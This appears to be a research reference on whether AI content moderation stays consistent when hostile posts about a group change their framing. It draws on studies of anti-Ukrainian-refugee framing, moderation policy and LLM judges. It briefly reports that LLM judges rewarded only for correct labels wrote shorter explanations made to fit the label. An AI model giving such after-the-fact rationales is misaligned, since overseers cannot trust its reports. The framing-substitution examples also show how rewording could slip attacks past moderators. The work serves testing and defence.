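# Robustness of AI content moderation to changes in how hostile narratives are framed

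## Hostile narratives, their framings and the systems that judge them

Online platforms moderate content by checking posts against a set of rules and removing, hiding or demoting those that break them. Rules on hate speech usually depend on protected characteristics, meaning traits such as religion or ethnicity for which a policy or law forbids attacking people. A campaign against a group can present it as a cost, a danger or a fraud without mentioning any such trait, and still make the same demand as a campaign that does mention one. A moderation system is robust to such reframing if it treats the different versions alike whenever they deserve the same verdict.

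Automated moderation mainly uses two kinds of model. A moderation classifier is trained on labelled posts and outputs a category or a score. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that follows instructions in a prompt to decide whether a post breaks a policy. Many platforms are now moving from classifiers to LLM judges.

### Narrative, framing and identity cue

A narrative is a story or claim about a group that many posts repeat in different words. Framing is the aspect of an issue that a text emphasizes, such as culture, cost, safety or dishonesty. An identity cue is a word or sign that marks a group by race, religion, nationality or a similar trait.

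Entman (1993), in *Framing*, described framing as selection and salience, meaning that a writer picks out some aspects of a situation and makes them more noticeable. Framing can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. One sentence may do several of these, and a text may leave some out. In Entman's example, US news that used the "cold war" framing picked out foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned their aggression and recommended American support for the other side. Readers can find a framing in keywords, stock phrases, images and what a text omits.

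Entman illustrated the power of framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the certain option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it. When the same option was described as "400 people will die", 22 percent did. Those two descriptions are logically equivalent, but different framings of a hostile post rarely are. "They cost too much" and "they are cheats" are different factual claims, and one may be true while the other is false. Two framings of an attack may therefore deserve different verdicts even if they end in the same demand.

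Researchers use the terms "frame" and "narrative" inconsistently. De Vreese and Lecheler, in *Framing Theory*, note that scholars share no single definition of framing. The definition they adopt describes a news frame as an organising idea or "story line", which is close to what others call a narrative. Ghafouri, McNeil and colleagues (2025), in *Framing Migration*, merge the terms and sort British parliamentary speeches into 61 "narrative frames". *Stepping Forward*, a text on automating the study of policy narratives, distinguishes them, defining a frame as the broader approach to a topic, which limits the story elements a narrator is likely to use. This distinction is useful for testing moderation because the tester wants to keep the story's target and conclusion fixed while changing the aspect that the text emphasises.

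Researchers need a list of categories to label framings consistently. *Policy Frames Codebook*, by Boydstun, Card and colleagues, lists 15 meant to fit any policy issue, including Economics, Security and Defense, Cultural Identity, and Crime and Punishment, with Other for anything the rest don't cover. Coders may give a sentence several codes, and they also choose one primary frame for the whole article, the one that comes across most strongly.

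Mendelsohn, Budak and Jurgens (2021), in *Modeling Framing in Immigration Discourse on Social Media*, applied these categories to tweets and added narrower ones that portray immigrants as heroes, victims or threats. The four threat categories cover threats to jobs, public order, public finances and national cohesion.

The running example in this reference is one hostile conclusion about a placeholder, [GROUP], argued in four ways. The wording is deliberately schematic, and the matches to published categories are approximate.

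| Framing | Schematic post | Nearest category in Boydstun and colleagues | Nearest category in Mendelsohn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | "[GROUP] do not share our faith or customs. They should be removed." | Cultural Identity; Morality and Ethics where religion is the point | Threat: National Cohesion |
| Cost | "[GROUP] use up public money. They should be removed." | Economics; Capacity and Resources | Threat: Fiscal |
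| Security | "[GROUP] are a danger to the public. They should be removed." | Security and Defense | Threat: Public Order |
| Fraud | "[GROUP] cheat to get what they receive. They should be removed." | None of its own; closest is Crime and Punishment | Threat: Fiscal |

Framing substitution means replacing one framing of a hostile narrative with another while keeping the same target and hostile conclusion. In Entman's terms, the problem, the cause and the moral judgment change, but the remedy stays the same.

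Neither list fits the example perfectly. The codebook has no category for fraud and puts deportation under Crime and Punishment, so a coder who goes by the demand rather than the reason for it could give all four posts the same code. Mendelsohn and colleagues put welfare abuse and the burden on resources into a single fiscal category. The example separates them because someone arguing about cost can blame people who have done nothing wrong, whereas someone alleging fraud accuses them of dishonesty.

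Even trained people find framings hard to label in short posts. The annotators in that study reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Some tweets give no reason for their hostility. For example, a tweet that expresses a wish to drive immigrants out may hint at criminality without stating it, but the annotators had instructions to take messages literally. A tester therefore has to write or check the framing of each post by hand rather than rely on an automatic label alone.

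### Three changes that are easy to confuse

Suppose a system flags the identity version of the example, and someone then edits the post. Three quite different edits could change the verdict.

- **Framing substitution.** "[GROUP] do not share our customs" becomes "[GROUP] use up public money". The post still names the group.
- **Cue removal.** The name of the group disappears and a general word such as "they" takes its place. The argument stays the same.
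- **Target swap.** [GROUP A] becomes [GROUP B], and every other word stays.

A verdict that changes after framing substitution suggests that the system depends on the kind of reason the post offers. A change after cue removal suggests that it depends on the group's name, though the change may also be justified, since a reader may no longer know whom the post attacks. A change after a target swap suggests that the system protects some groups better than others. Real campaigns often make two of these edits at once, so a missed post can't be attributed to either edit alone.

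The separation is incomplete even in principle. An identity framing adds its own identity cues, such as words for faith or custom, which disappear when the framing changes to cost. Keeping the group's name in every version reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Most existing research addresses one of these edits or measures something related. Identity-swap studies, which put different groups into the same sentence, test the target swap. Studies of implicit hate speech, meaning attacks made by implication without slurs or open insults, come closest to testing cue removal, but their evidence is indirect because the posts usually differ in topic and target as well, and many still name the group. Studies of topic cues test whether a subject's vocabulary affects a classifier's decisions, which is relevant to framing, but they don't need to hold the attack constant.

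Framing research usually leaves out moderation. Mendelsohn and colleagues collected over 2.66 million tweets, each containing a term such as "immigrant" or "migration". Because every tweet names the topic or the group while the framing varies freely, the data are a good record of how framings differ when such words are present. But the researchers trained models to recognise framings and did not test whether a moderation system would flag the tweets. A direct test of framing substitution would need one attack on one named group, written in several framings, and a moderation verdict on each version.

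### How a classifier reaches a score

To build a moderation classifier, annotators first label a large number of posts, for instance as toxic or not toxic. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model turns the text of a new post into numbers, combines them using those weights and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. The platform chooses a threshold and acts on posts that score above it.

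No written rule enters at this last stage. The classifier reflects a policy only as far as the annotators' labels did.

The best-known example is Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and that handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), the service took a short text without the surrounding conversation and scored only the first 501 characters. Jigsaw defined toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make people leave a discussion. A score of 0.8 did not mean that 80 percent of readers would object, or that the post was severe. Jigsaw had normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic, unlike any real platform, and users often chose thresholds separately for each study.

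This matters for the running example because toxicity and hate speech differ. A calmly worded cost argument may not be rude, so a low toxicity score for it could be a correct answer to the question Jigsaw asked and still be useless to a platform whose rules forbid the attack. Hartmann and colleagues also report, from earlier audits, that Perspective systematically missed implicit hate speech, while in Jigsaw's own early tests the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Both results are consistent with a model that relies heavily on surface wording, but neither isolates the effect of framing.

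### How an LLM judge applies a written policy

An LLM judge receives the policy along with the post. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, set out the procedure used in their work at Meta. The prompt *q* joins three pieces of text:

*q* = instruction + policy + content

The model then gives a probability that the content violates the policy, and the system flags the post if

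P(violation | *q*) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Engineers set τ on a separate batch of labelled posts to reach a target for precision (the share of flagged posts that really violate) or recall (the share of violating posts that the system flags). So an LLM judge can have a score and a threshold just as a classifier does. What changes is that the policy is now part of the input.

Many LLM judges also write out their reasoning before the verdict. That reasoning often determines the label before the model reaches it, so the label's probability tends to be near 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues smoothed the score by sampling several lines of reasoning and combining the results. Comparisons of four framings should probably do the same, since a single run could make a slight difference in confidence look like a complete reversal.

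A model's stated reasoning is useful to testers. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content* (2026), for example, asked models for a short explanation and exact quotations from the policy, which would show whether a model had cited one rule for the identity version and another for the fraud version. The reasoning is weaker evidence of why the model decided as it did. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only correct final labels, explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and the models increasingly produced rationales to suit the label.

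Putting the policy in the prompt, or "policy-as-prompt", lets a platform change its rules by editing a sentence, with no retraining. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) acknowledges this advantage but concludes that the approach is not stable enough by itself. One reason is that even minor changes in how a policy is worded or presented can alter the verdict on an unchanged post (*Case as Judge*, 2026). A test of framing therefore has to keep the policy text identical throughout. Otherwise, a difference between the cost and identity versions might come from the rules rather than the posts.

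The two kinds of system are starting to overlap. In October 2026 the company Musubi announced PolicyLM-1.7B, a small model with downloadable weights that applies a plain-English policy in under 50 milliseconds and returns only a yes or no (Сизов, 2026, *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту*). It is meant to match a classifier's speed and cost without being retrained when the policy changes.

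### The move from scoring services to LLMs

Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with migration. Staff at the forum software company Discourse have advised users of its Perspective plugin to switch to an LLM-based one. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), an audit of reclaimed slurs, treats the closure as part of a broader shift to LLM moderation.

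Large platforms are making a similar move, in part to replace human reviewers. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. The heise online article *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the Financial Times, reported that LLMs had already replaced half of human review requests and that AI was expected to handle nine in ten tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026.

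The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists better explanations and fewer wrongful removals among the possible benefits. It also warns that LLMs struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has asked for public comments on how to test and audit such systems.

### Two kinds of error, and what an average can hide

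A false negative is a violating post that the system misses, and a false positive is an acceptable post that it flags. If the policy forbids all four versions of the running example and the system flags only the identity version, the other three are false negatives. If the system also flags a news report on what housing [GROUP] costs a city, the report is a false positive.

Overall accuracy combines wrongly flagged posts with missed violations, and it mostly reflects how the system handles common kinds of post. In an invented test of 10,000 posts, 9,000 are acceptable and 1,000 violate the policy. Of the violating posts, 850 use an identity framing, and 50 each use cost, security and fraud framings. The system wrongly flags 90 acceptable posts and misses 17 identity posts, 5 cost posts, 5 security posts and 30 fraud posts. Its accuracy is 98.5 percent and it catches 94 percent of violations,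 but it misses 60 percent of the fraud posts. A campaign that switched to the fraud framing would mostly get through.

Company figures tend to be averages of this kind. According to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta told the Guardian that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10 percent more violations. Employees in the same article complained that the AI misses nuance and removes posts it should leave up. Both accounts could be accurate, but neither includes an error rate for any particular framing.

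Treating all four versions the same way is not enough either, because a system can do that by missing all of them or by flagging every post that mentions [GROUP]. Moving the threshold does not reliably fix a gap between versions. Suppose the identity version scores 0.9, the fraud version 0.55, and the threshold is 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches the fraud version, but it also flags every acceptable post that scores between 0.5 and 0.7, which might include a court report on a fraud trial whose defendant belongs to [GROUP].

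## How campaigns against migrants change their framing

The running example assumes that a campaign can keep its target and its demand while changing its reasons. Real campaigns fit this pattern less neatly. Before millions of Ukrainians fled Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, radical-right parties in Central and Eastern Europe had for years opposed refugees from the Middle East and Africa on grounds of religion, race and culture. Those grounds were hard to apply to Ukrainians, most of whom are white, European and Christian. The parties first called them culturally close, but soon attacked them as criminals and welfare cheats.

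### From culturally close to "welfare tourists"

The evidence for that shift is 459 posts about Ukrainian refugees from 24 February 2022 to 31 March 2023, which a researcher compiled from party and politicians' accounts on Facebook, X and Telegram. Of these, 235 came from Alternative for Germany (AfD), 115 from Poland's Confederation, 64 from two Czech parties, Freedom and Direct Democracy and Trikolora, and 45 from Bulgaria's Revival. All five parties were in opposition.

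The researcher and an assistant coded posts for two narratives. One concerned whether Ukrainians deserved refuge, and had four framings: cultural and religious closeness, the reason for flight, gender and age, and whether help should reach people nearer home. The other presented Ukrainians as a threat, and had three framings: danger to internal stability, links to fascism, and social and economic burden. A post could receive several codes, but each phrase only one. The internal stability category combined crime with loss of national identity and population replacement, so the coding does not fully separate a security framing from an identity framing.

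In March and April 2022 the parties mostly stressed their closeness to Ukrainians. AfD and Confederation contrasted Ukrainians with "illegal economic migrants" from the Middle East and North Africa, and AfD politicians mocked African students who had fled Ukraine as impostors. Both parties thus used identity to welcome one group and exclude another in the same post. Revival, the most openly pro-Russian of the five, made no such comparison and claimed that only people from the Donbas region were real refugees.

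The welcome soon gave way to hostility. Politicians began to say that neighbouring countries should take the refugees, or that help should go to Ukraine itself. They also spread stories of vandalism, theft, drunk driving and unpaid restaurant bills. Posts about crime and fascism peaked in March 2022 and then slowly declined, while posts about economic and social burden remained common throughout the thirteen months.

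These burden posts made several accusations. Some presented Ukrainians as rich holidaymakers with expensive cars who lived in hotels at public expense. Others listed free transport, healthcare and cash payments, and contrasted them with pensioners who could not heat their homes. AfD and Confederation politicians also described refugees as calculating people who picked a country for its benefits. In the running example's terms, such posts mix cost with fraud, because they portray a secretly rich refugee as both expensive and dishonest.

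Some of the accusations grew out of real decisions. The Bulgarian government housed Ukrainians in resort hotels, but had put Syrians and Afghans in trailers and asylum centres. In the German town of Lörrach, a municipal housing company gave notice to 40 tenants to make room for 100 refugees, and the AfD used the case as a symbol of national policy.

### Where the substitution account fits badly

There are several reasons in the same posts to doubt that this history shows framing substitution, with arguments about cost replacing those about religion and race once the older arguments no longer worked.

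Substitution, as defined earlier, keeps the target and the hostile conclusion. The parties' conclusion about Ukrainians changed from a qualified welcome to rejection, so the pattern looks like substitution only if the target is refugees in general. On that reading, the parties kept opposing refugees and used other arguments against Ukrainians, whom their usual argument did not cover. Those arguments were hardly new, since the parties had already accused Syrians and Afghans of abusing welfare.

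The timing also fits poorly with a clean switch between framings, in which one would fall as another rose. Crime stories peaked in March 2022, while the parties were still calling Ukrainians culturally close, and complaints about cost appeared alongside both.

Identity attacks also came back in a different form. Politicians who had warned of "Islamization" now warned of "Ukrainization". Confederation campaigned under that slogan in 2022, but Polish far-right groups had used it since 2018, well before the refugees arrived. In Bulgaria, Czechia and Poland, politicians linked refugees to Ukrainian nationalist and SS units of the Second World War. With no difference of race or religion to point to, one Confederation politician attacked the whole nation's character, arguing that cruelty towards Poles had been part of the Ukrainian mentality for centuries.

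Czech and German politicians treated Ukrainian Roma differently from other Ukrainians. They denied that Roma were real war refugees, on the grounds that some spoke only Romani or held Hungarian passports, and accused them of draining the welfare system. These fraud accusations targeted an ethnic group, so a campaign can shift its framing from culture to fraud while becoming more explicit about ethnicity.

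Rising prices are a simpler explanation for the talk of cost. Households across the region were paying more for food and energy, and support for accepting Ukrainians was falling. Between March and July 2022, it fell from 60 to 49 percent in Germany and from 65 to 49 percent in Poland. In Czechia, opposition to accepting them rose from 13 to 27 percent between spring and autumn. Politicians who followed their voters would have talked about money regardless of a platform's rules. The parties' posts may also have helped turn opinion against accepting Ukrainians.

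The researcher who compiled the posts thinks that several of the parties, which were friendly to Russia, complained about refugees to weaken support for Ukraine without defending the invasion. If so, the cost framing disguised a position on foreign policy rather than hostility to an ethnic group.

Some of the wider campaign was certainly deliberate. The Social Media Lab, summarising work by Anatoliy Gruzd, Philip Mai and Omar Taleb on anti-refugee tweets, describes pro-Kremlin disinformation that aimed to portray Ukrainian refugees as a destabilising force. But the organisers did not necessarily plan a change of framing, and may have used the security argument from the start.

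### Syrians and Ukrainians on German and Italian Twitter

Ordinary users shape framing alongside parties, because they choose which arguments spread. *Polarization and Networked Framing* compares German-language tweets from five weeks of 2015, when many Syrians were arriving, with tweets from the first five weeks of the war in Ukraine. The researchers collected 551,873 tweets from the first period and 236,034 from the second, all containing a German word for "refugee". They sorted users into communities by who retweeted whom, and read the ten most retweeted posts of each day.

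In 2015, solidarity with refugees dominated. The first hostile material to reach the top was about Islam. One newspaper reported that Salafists, who follow an ultraconservative form of Islam, were organising among the refugees. Another reported that Gulf states wanted to build 200 mosques in Germany.

In 2022 about 66 percent of the top tweets clearly supported Ukrainian refugees, 21 percent clearly opposed them, 21 percent were ambiguous, and 6 percent presented the arrivals as a security risk. The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. Most of the ambiguous tweets suggested that many of the arrivals were migrants from other countries, not Ukrainians. Cost was also a prominent theme from early March, including claims that refugees received more than German pensioners.

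The "not really Ukrainian" tweets look most like a deliberate indirect attack. They often passed as jokes and did not openly reject Ukrainians. The text questioned people's status, while the attached pictures showed dark-skinned men, so the racial cue had moved from the text to the pictures. Some AfD politicians posted viral tweets of this kind. The researchers interpret the framing as a strategy to attract anti-refugee voters without alienating a public that sympathised with Ukraine.

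That interpretation is based on what the tweets contained and who promoted them, not on evidence of planning. Events also influenced the framing, which appeared daily after 4 March, when the Swiss newspaper *NZZ* reported a police union's worry about African migrants among the refugees. Similar rumours had circulated since the war began, so the report strengthened an existing framing.

The people tweeting also changed. Between 2015 and 2022, the anti-refugee community grew from 16 to 23 percent of users in the communities that the researchers classified. Its members retweeted each other an average of 4.36 times each, up from 3.67, while the average among pro-refugee users fell from 4.75 to 1.91. Its most retweeted accounts were mainly established media in 2015 but mainly individuals and alternative outlets by 2022. A different mix of framings in 2022 may therefore reflect a change in who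 was tweeting, even if no individual changed their argument.

The same difficulty arises in an analysis of 400,000 tweets from Italian Twitter during the two crises. It found that the anti-refugee community had acquired new opinion leaders since 2015 and could still influence the debate. The pro-Ukrainian community had grown by taking in previously neutral users, but its members were only loosely connected. These findings about users' positions and influence show that attitudes shifted between the two crises, but not whether the same people gave new reasons for attacking refugees.

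### Polish posts often combine several framings

Two Polish publications from 2026 look more closely at framings, though they cover a single year. For *Cyfrowe linie podziału* ("Digital dividing lines"), Olszowski, Piróg and Masłyk (2026) collected 56,044 posts on X from 22 February to the end of December 2022 that contained the Polish for "Ukrainians" and "in Poland". They then hand-coded the 20 most reposted posts of each month from March to December, 200 in all, for framing and for stance towards the migrants. On the stance scale, 0 means opposed, 0.5 neutral and 1 supportive.

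Of the 200 posts, 120 were negative, 43 positive and 37 neutral. The 60 percent negative share describes the most reposted posts and may not hold for all 56,044. Positive posts were reposted more, with an average of 149 reposts compared with 98 for negative ones.

The researchers also divided users into clusters by their interactions. A nationalist cluster produced 132 of the 200 posts, and 114 of those were negative. The clusters around the governing party and the liberal opposition were both strongly favourable to Ukrainians.

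| Framing | Posts (of 200) | Posts from the nationalist cluster | Average stance, all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between groups | 100 | 81 | 0.15 |
| Aid to Ukrainians | 93 | 72 | 0.18 |
| Migrants' traits | 69 | 52 | 0.27 |
| Blame on the authorities | 52 | 44 | 0.10 |
| Economic gains or losses | 42 | 35 | 0.19 |
| Effects on individuals | 31 | 3 | 0.85 |
| Second World War | 20 | 18 | 0.00 |

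Across all ten framings in the study, the coders assigned 510 codes to 200 posts, or about two and a half per post, so posts commonly combined framings. A statistical analysis of which framings appeared together linked migration and the Second World War with complaints about economic and moral harm, a combination especially common in the nationalist cluster. These posts portrayed Ukrainians as both heirs to an old enemy and a present expense, adding economic complaints to the attacks on identity without replacing them. A test that gives each post one framing is therefore simpler than the material moderators see.

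The calendar explains part of the variation. The nationalist cluster was most active in July and August, around the 11 July anniversary of the wartime massacres of Poles in Volhynia by Ukrainian nationalists. Negative posts drew the most reposts at the beginning and end of the year. Olszowski and colleagues link the first peak to shock at the sudden arrivals, and the second to fatigue and mounting costs. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them against prices or public spending.

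*Framing the crisis* (Piróg, Olszowski and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same results from 55,035 posts. Sixty percent were negative, positive posts spread more widely, and users formed the same four main clusters. The two publications share the same keywords, year and most of their researchers, so they should count as one body of evidence, not as a study and its replication.

Because every post had to name Ukrainians, neither publication can show whether some users kept the argument and dropped the name.

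Newspapers are a useful comparison because their editors are not bound by a platform's hate speech rules. *The Evolution of Media Narratives on Ukrainian Refugees in Poland (2022–2024)* (Batko, Turska and Tatarczyk, 2025) describes a shift from solidarity to tension in two Polish newspapers. If newspaper coverage also became less sympathetic, moderation is unlikely to be the whole reason for the change online.

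Discussion of Ukraine has also become routine enough to continue without a specific event to prompt it. Res Futura's *Ukraina w polskich social media* (2026) counted between 8,637 and 9,181 mentions a day on 1–3 May 2026, when no single event was driving them. The count includes friendly and neutral posts. Facebook accounted for 45 percent of the mentions and X for 19 percent, but X attracted 47 percent of the reactions, comments and shares. Studies of X alone therefore cover the platform with the most engagement per mention but miss most of the mentions.

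### What Hungarian survey experiments say about race and religion

Surveys in Hungary help explain why the parties would have found race and religion weak arguments against Ukrainians. By the end of 2016, most Hungarians opposed admitting any refugees. In April 2022, nearly 90 percent of 1,023 adults said the country should admit some or all refugees. Support had declined by November, in a survey of another 1,000 people, but was still higher than at any point in the previous decade.

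To find out why, the researchers ran two experiments within the April survey. They asked each person about refugees from either Afghanistan or Pakistan, and about refugees from either Ukraine or Belarus, choosing the country at random in both cases. Hungarian media had reported heavily on the conflicts in Afghanistan and Ukraine. Comparing the two pairs separates the effect of fleeing a conflict from the effect of being European. In simplified form, the model was

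support = α + β × Europe + γ × conflict + δ × (Europe × conflict)

where "Europe" is 1 for Ukraine and Belarus and 0 otherwise, and "conflict" is 1 for Ukraine and Afghanistan and 0 otherwise. The term δ measures how much more a conflict raised support for European refugees than for non-European ones. It came to about 1.1 points on a five-point scale. Conflict alone made no significant difference, so respondents were not reliably more willing to accept Afghans than Pakistanis. They did prefer Belarusians to Pakistanis.

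Another part of the survey is more relevant to framing. The researchers asked some respondents how important it was for refugees to share Hungarian values, and others how important it was for them to come from a country with white European heritage. The answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.13), even though a question about values sounds acceptable and many people would avoid one about race. This doesn't prove that respondents understood the two questions the same way, and a sample of this size could have missed a small difference.

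Identity clearly still influenced whom Hungarians would accept. That is consistent with politicians hiding nothing and using other arguments to turn opinion against Ukrainians because appeals to race or religion would have gained them little. Because identity still mattered, a post about cost may also draw some of its appeal from attitudes to race and religion that it never mentions, which makes motive hard to infer from wording.

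### Displaced people who share citizenship with their hosts

Another way to examine the substitution account is to look at groups that share their accusers' race, religion and nationality. Internally displaced people have had to leave their homes but remain in their own country. Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk (2026) point out in *WarBias* that they usually share citizenship, and often a language, with the communities that receive them. Attitudes towards foreigners therefore can't explain stereotypes about them.

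WarBias is a Ukrainian and English test set for language models. It covers 120 stereotypes drawn from research and monitoring reports, 46 about displaced people and 74 about military veterans. The stereotypes about displaced people include that they constantly depend on assistance, pay rent late and damage rented homes. In the research behind the list, host communities in Colombia and Azerbaijan accused displaced people of avoiding work and using their status to obtain benefits and jobs. In Cyprus, displaced people were accused of greed.

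Veterans also face accusations of cheating, although the Ukrainian public widely respects them. The list includes claims that they fake injuries, obtain their status by fraud and receive benefits they do not deserve. Annotators rated from 0 to 100 how serious the consequences would be if many people believed each claim. The claim about undeserved benefits scored 85, and the claim about fraudulent status scored 72. A claim that displaced people damage rented housing scored 82. Each score is the average of only two ratings.

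If people also accuse fellow citizens and respected soldiers of cheating and costing too much, then these accusations don't always replace a racial or religious attack. Finding them in a campaign against migrants is therefore weak evidence that the campaign is concealing such an attack.

About 1.5 million Belgians fled the German invasion of 1914, some of them to Britain. Makovska and colleagues describe how sympathy for them faded as the war went on, until pressure on housing set off an anti-Belgian riot in Fulham, London. In a 2024 Ukrainian survey, host residents most often attributed tension with displaced people to changes in the housing market.

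Identity still plays some part in these cases. One of the most severely rated claims, at 84, is that displaced people are inclined to collaborate with occupation authorities. This presents them as a security threat because of where they come from. Regional origin can be used against displaced people in some of the ways that nationality is used in campaigns against foreigners.

WarBias records which claims exist, with no measure of how common they are or when they spread. It also tests whether language models lean towards them. For each claim, the test compares a stereotypical sentence with one that counters it. Since some sentences are simply more probable than others, the researchers score each sentence *x* against a control *x*ₙ, in which a neutral word such as "people" replaces the name of the group:

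δ(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − log *p*(*x*ₙ)

A model is counted as preferring the stereotype when δ is higher for the stereotypical sentence, and a model that does so in 50 percent of cases has no overall leaning. In Ukrainian, four of six models favoured stereotypes about displaced people, veterans or both. Gemma-3-12B did so in 73.9 percent of cases for displaced people and 65.3 percent for veterans. Most of the English scores were close to balanced, though the English text is a machine translation that nobody had yet reviewed. The scores measure what a model associates with a group, not whether it would flag a post that made the accusation.

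Both groups also fall outside the lists of protected characteristics that many bias tests draw their categories from. A system tested only on race, religion and similar traits could perform well without having been tested on the people in WarBias.

### In Singapore, the framing depends on the target

The comparisons between Syrians and Ukrainians are all limited because the framing and the target change together. Data from Singapore indicate how much this could matter. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (Ferrara, 2026) analysed 31.0 million posts and comments from 2025 on Facebook, Reddit and YouTube. About 1.76 million mentioned one of eleven groups, and a language model checked against human judgments identified 3,323 of these as hateful.

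Economic threat appeared in 36 percent of hateful comments about Indian professionals who had migrated under the CECA trade agreement and 35 percent of those about migrant workers. It appeared in 4 percent of hateful comments about Muslims and 2 percent of those about Christians. Religious threat appeared in 38 percent of hateful comments about Muslims and 63 percent of those about Christians, but in no more than 2 percent of those about either group of workers.

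The figures compare attacks on different groups, so they do not show attackers changing their argument against any one group. But differences like these could easily create that impression in a dataset. If users shifted from attacking Muslims to attacking migrant workers, economic arguments would make up a larger share of all hateful comments, even if every user kept saying the same things about each group. Showing that one argument has replaced another requires tracking each group separately over time.

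Ferrara also looked for surges in hate around ten events of 2025, including the general election, arrests over planned attacks and a ministerial statement on race and religion. None produced a significant rise, even in hate against the group most closely concerned. With about 64 hateful comments in an average week-long window, the test could reliably detect only increases of about 53 percent or more. It also measured only the amount of hate, so events may still change its framing, including the reasons people give for their attacks.

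On Facebook, hateful comments about Indian professionals, mainland Chinese and migrant workers were significantly more likely to receive engagement, while those about Muslims and Christians were not. Campaigners who noticed this would have a motive to present a group as an economic problem even on a platform with no rules. Engagement includes hostile replies, though, and the comparison is again between different target groups.

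### Telling deliberate substitution from a response to events

Campaigners might deliberately change their framing to stay within a platform's rules, or to persuade an audience that would reject the old argument. They might instead be reacting to prices, policies and news. These explanations lead to different expectations, although more than one could apply to the same campaign.

| What to compare | Avoiding platform rules | Adapting to an audience | Responding to events |
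|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The change follows new rules or a wave of removals | The change follows a shift in opinion or engagement | The change follows a price rise, a policy decision or a news report |
| The same account on two platforms | Framing differs with the strictness of the rules | Framing differs with the audience | Framing is similar on both |
| Attacks on other groups | The change is largest for groups that the rules protect | The change is largest for groups that the public favours | Cost arguments increase against many groups at once |
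| The demand | Stays the same | Stays the same or becomes milder | May change with the event |

None of the studies of Ukrainian refugees made the comparison in the second row, though the 459 party posts came from three platforms. Some AfD politicians preferred Telegram to the larger networks. If the same politicians discussed culture on Telegram and cost on Facebook in the same week, prices could not explain the difference. Facebook banned Confederation from January 2022 to March 2023, so all of the party's posts in that collection come from X. Researchers could also compare what it published on each platform after the ban ended.

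A change in one platform's rules would permit a more formal test. Let *S* be the share of a campaign's hostile posts that use an identity framing on the platform with the new rules, and *L* the same share on a platform whose rules stayed as they were. The estimated effect of the rules is

*D* = (*S* after − *S* before) − (*L* after − *L* before)

Suppose the identity share falls from 50 to 20 percent on the first platform and from 50 to 45 percent on the second. Then *D* is −30 − (−5), or −25 percentage points. Events that affected both platforms equally cancel out. The calculation must follow the same accounts and the same target throughout. Otherwise, new speakers, like those on German Twitter, or a new mix of targets could account for the whole difference.

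Moderation can make a campaign appear to have changed its framing when it hasn't. If a platform deletes identity attacks but leaves cost attacks up, an archive that researchers search months later will contain mostly cost attacks. Researchers can avoid this error by collecting posts as they appear or by obtaining the platform's records of what it removed.

Even a large and well-timed change in framing would leave intention uncertain, because users also learn from each other which posts survive and which ones spread. Internal instructions, testimony from organisers, or drafts in which a campaign keeps its target and demand but rewrites the reason would be stronger evidence. The studies of Ukrainian refugees contain no such evidence, but they do show that the same parties and communities attacked the refugees over crime, history, cost and fraud, often at the same time. A moderation system has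 to handle all of these framings, whether or not anyone planned them.

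## Deciding which reframed posts deserve the same verdict

A platform's policy may forbid an attack on a group's religion but allow a complaint about the group's cost, so a system that flags only the first may be correct. A tester therefore has to work out which verdict the policy requires for each post before running any test.

Hostile posts stay online for two reasons. Sometimes the policy does not cover the post, so leaving it up is the correct decision, and only a change to the policy can close that gap. In other cases the policy covers the post but the system misses it, an error that better training data may make less common.

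The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* describes a clear error by Meta. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted the image with a caption accusing Jewish people of blackmailing politicians. Meta's policy forbids claims that Jewish people control political institutions, but the company left the post up until the Board asked about it. Existing rules also covered the hateful posts containing emojis in a February 2026 decision, in which the Board advised Meta to audit the data that trains its automated systems.

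Nobody outside Meta knows how common such errors are. The company has told the Oversight Board that it now relies more on user reports and less on proactive detection for many violations, including hateful conduct. It had promised performance data from a new measurement system but had not shared any when the Board published the case. A post may stay up because no model ever judged it, so the posts that remain on Facebook are weak evidence of how Meta's models behave.

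### What four platforms forbid people to say about migrants

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy covers direct attacks on people because of protected characteristics such as race, ethnicity, national origin and religious affiliation. It sorts attacks into two tiers. Tier 1, the more severe, includes slurs, comparisons to insects or viruses, and allegations that a group's members are sexual predators or violent criminals. Tier 2 includes insults, such as allegations of dishonesty or "basic criminality", and calls for exclusion. The policy protects refugees, migrants, immigrants and asylum seekers only from Tier 1 attacks.

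The verdict can therefore depend on which noun a post uses for the people it targets. Meta's *Post Stating "Stop Hiring Khmer People"* (2026) concerns a Thai post that urged people not to support companies employing Cambodians. Meta first left it up, then removed it as a call for economic exclusion. If the post had said "migrants", the policy would have allowed it, because calls for economic exclusion are Tier 2 attacks and Tier 2 does not protect migrants. Test results for posts about a nationality may therefore not carry over to posts about migrants in general.

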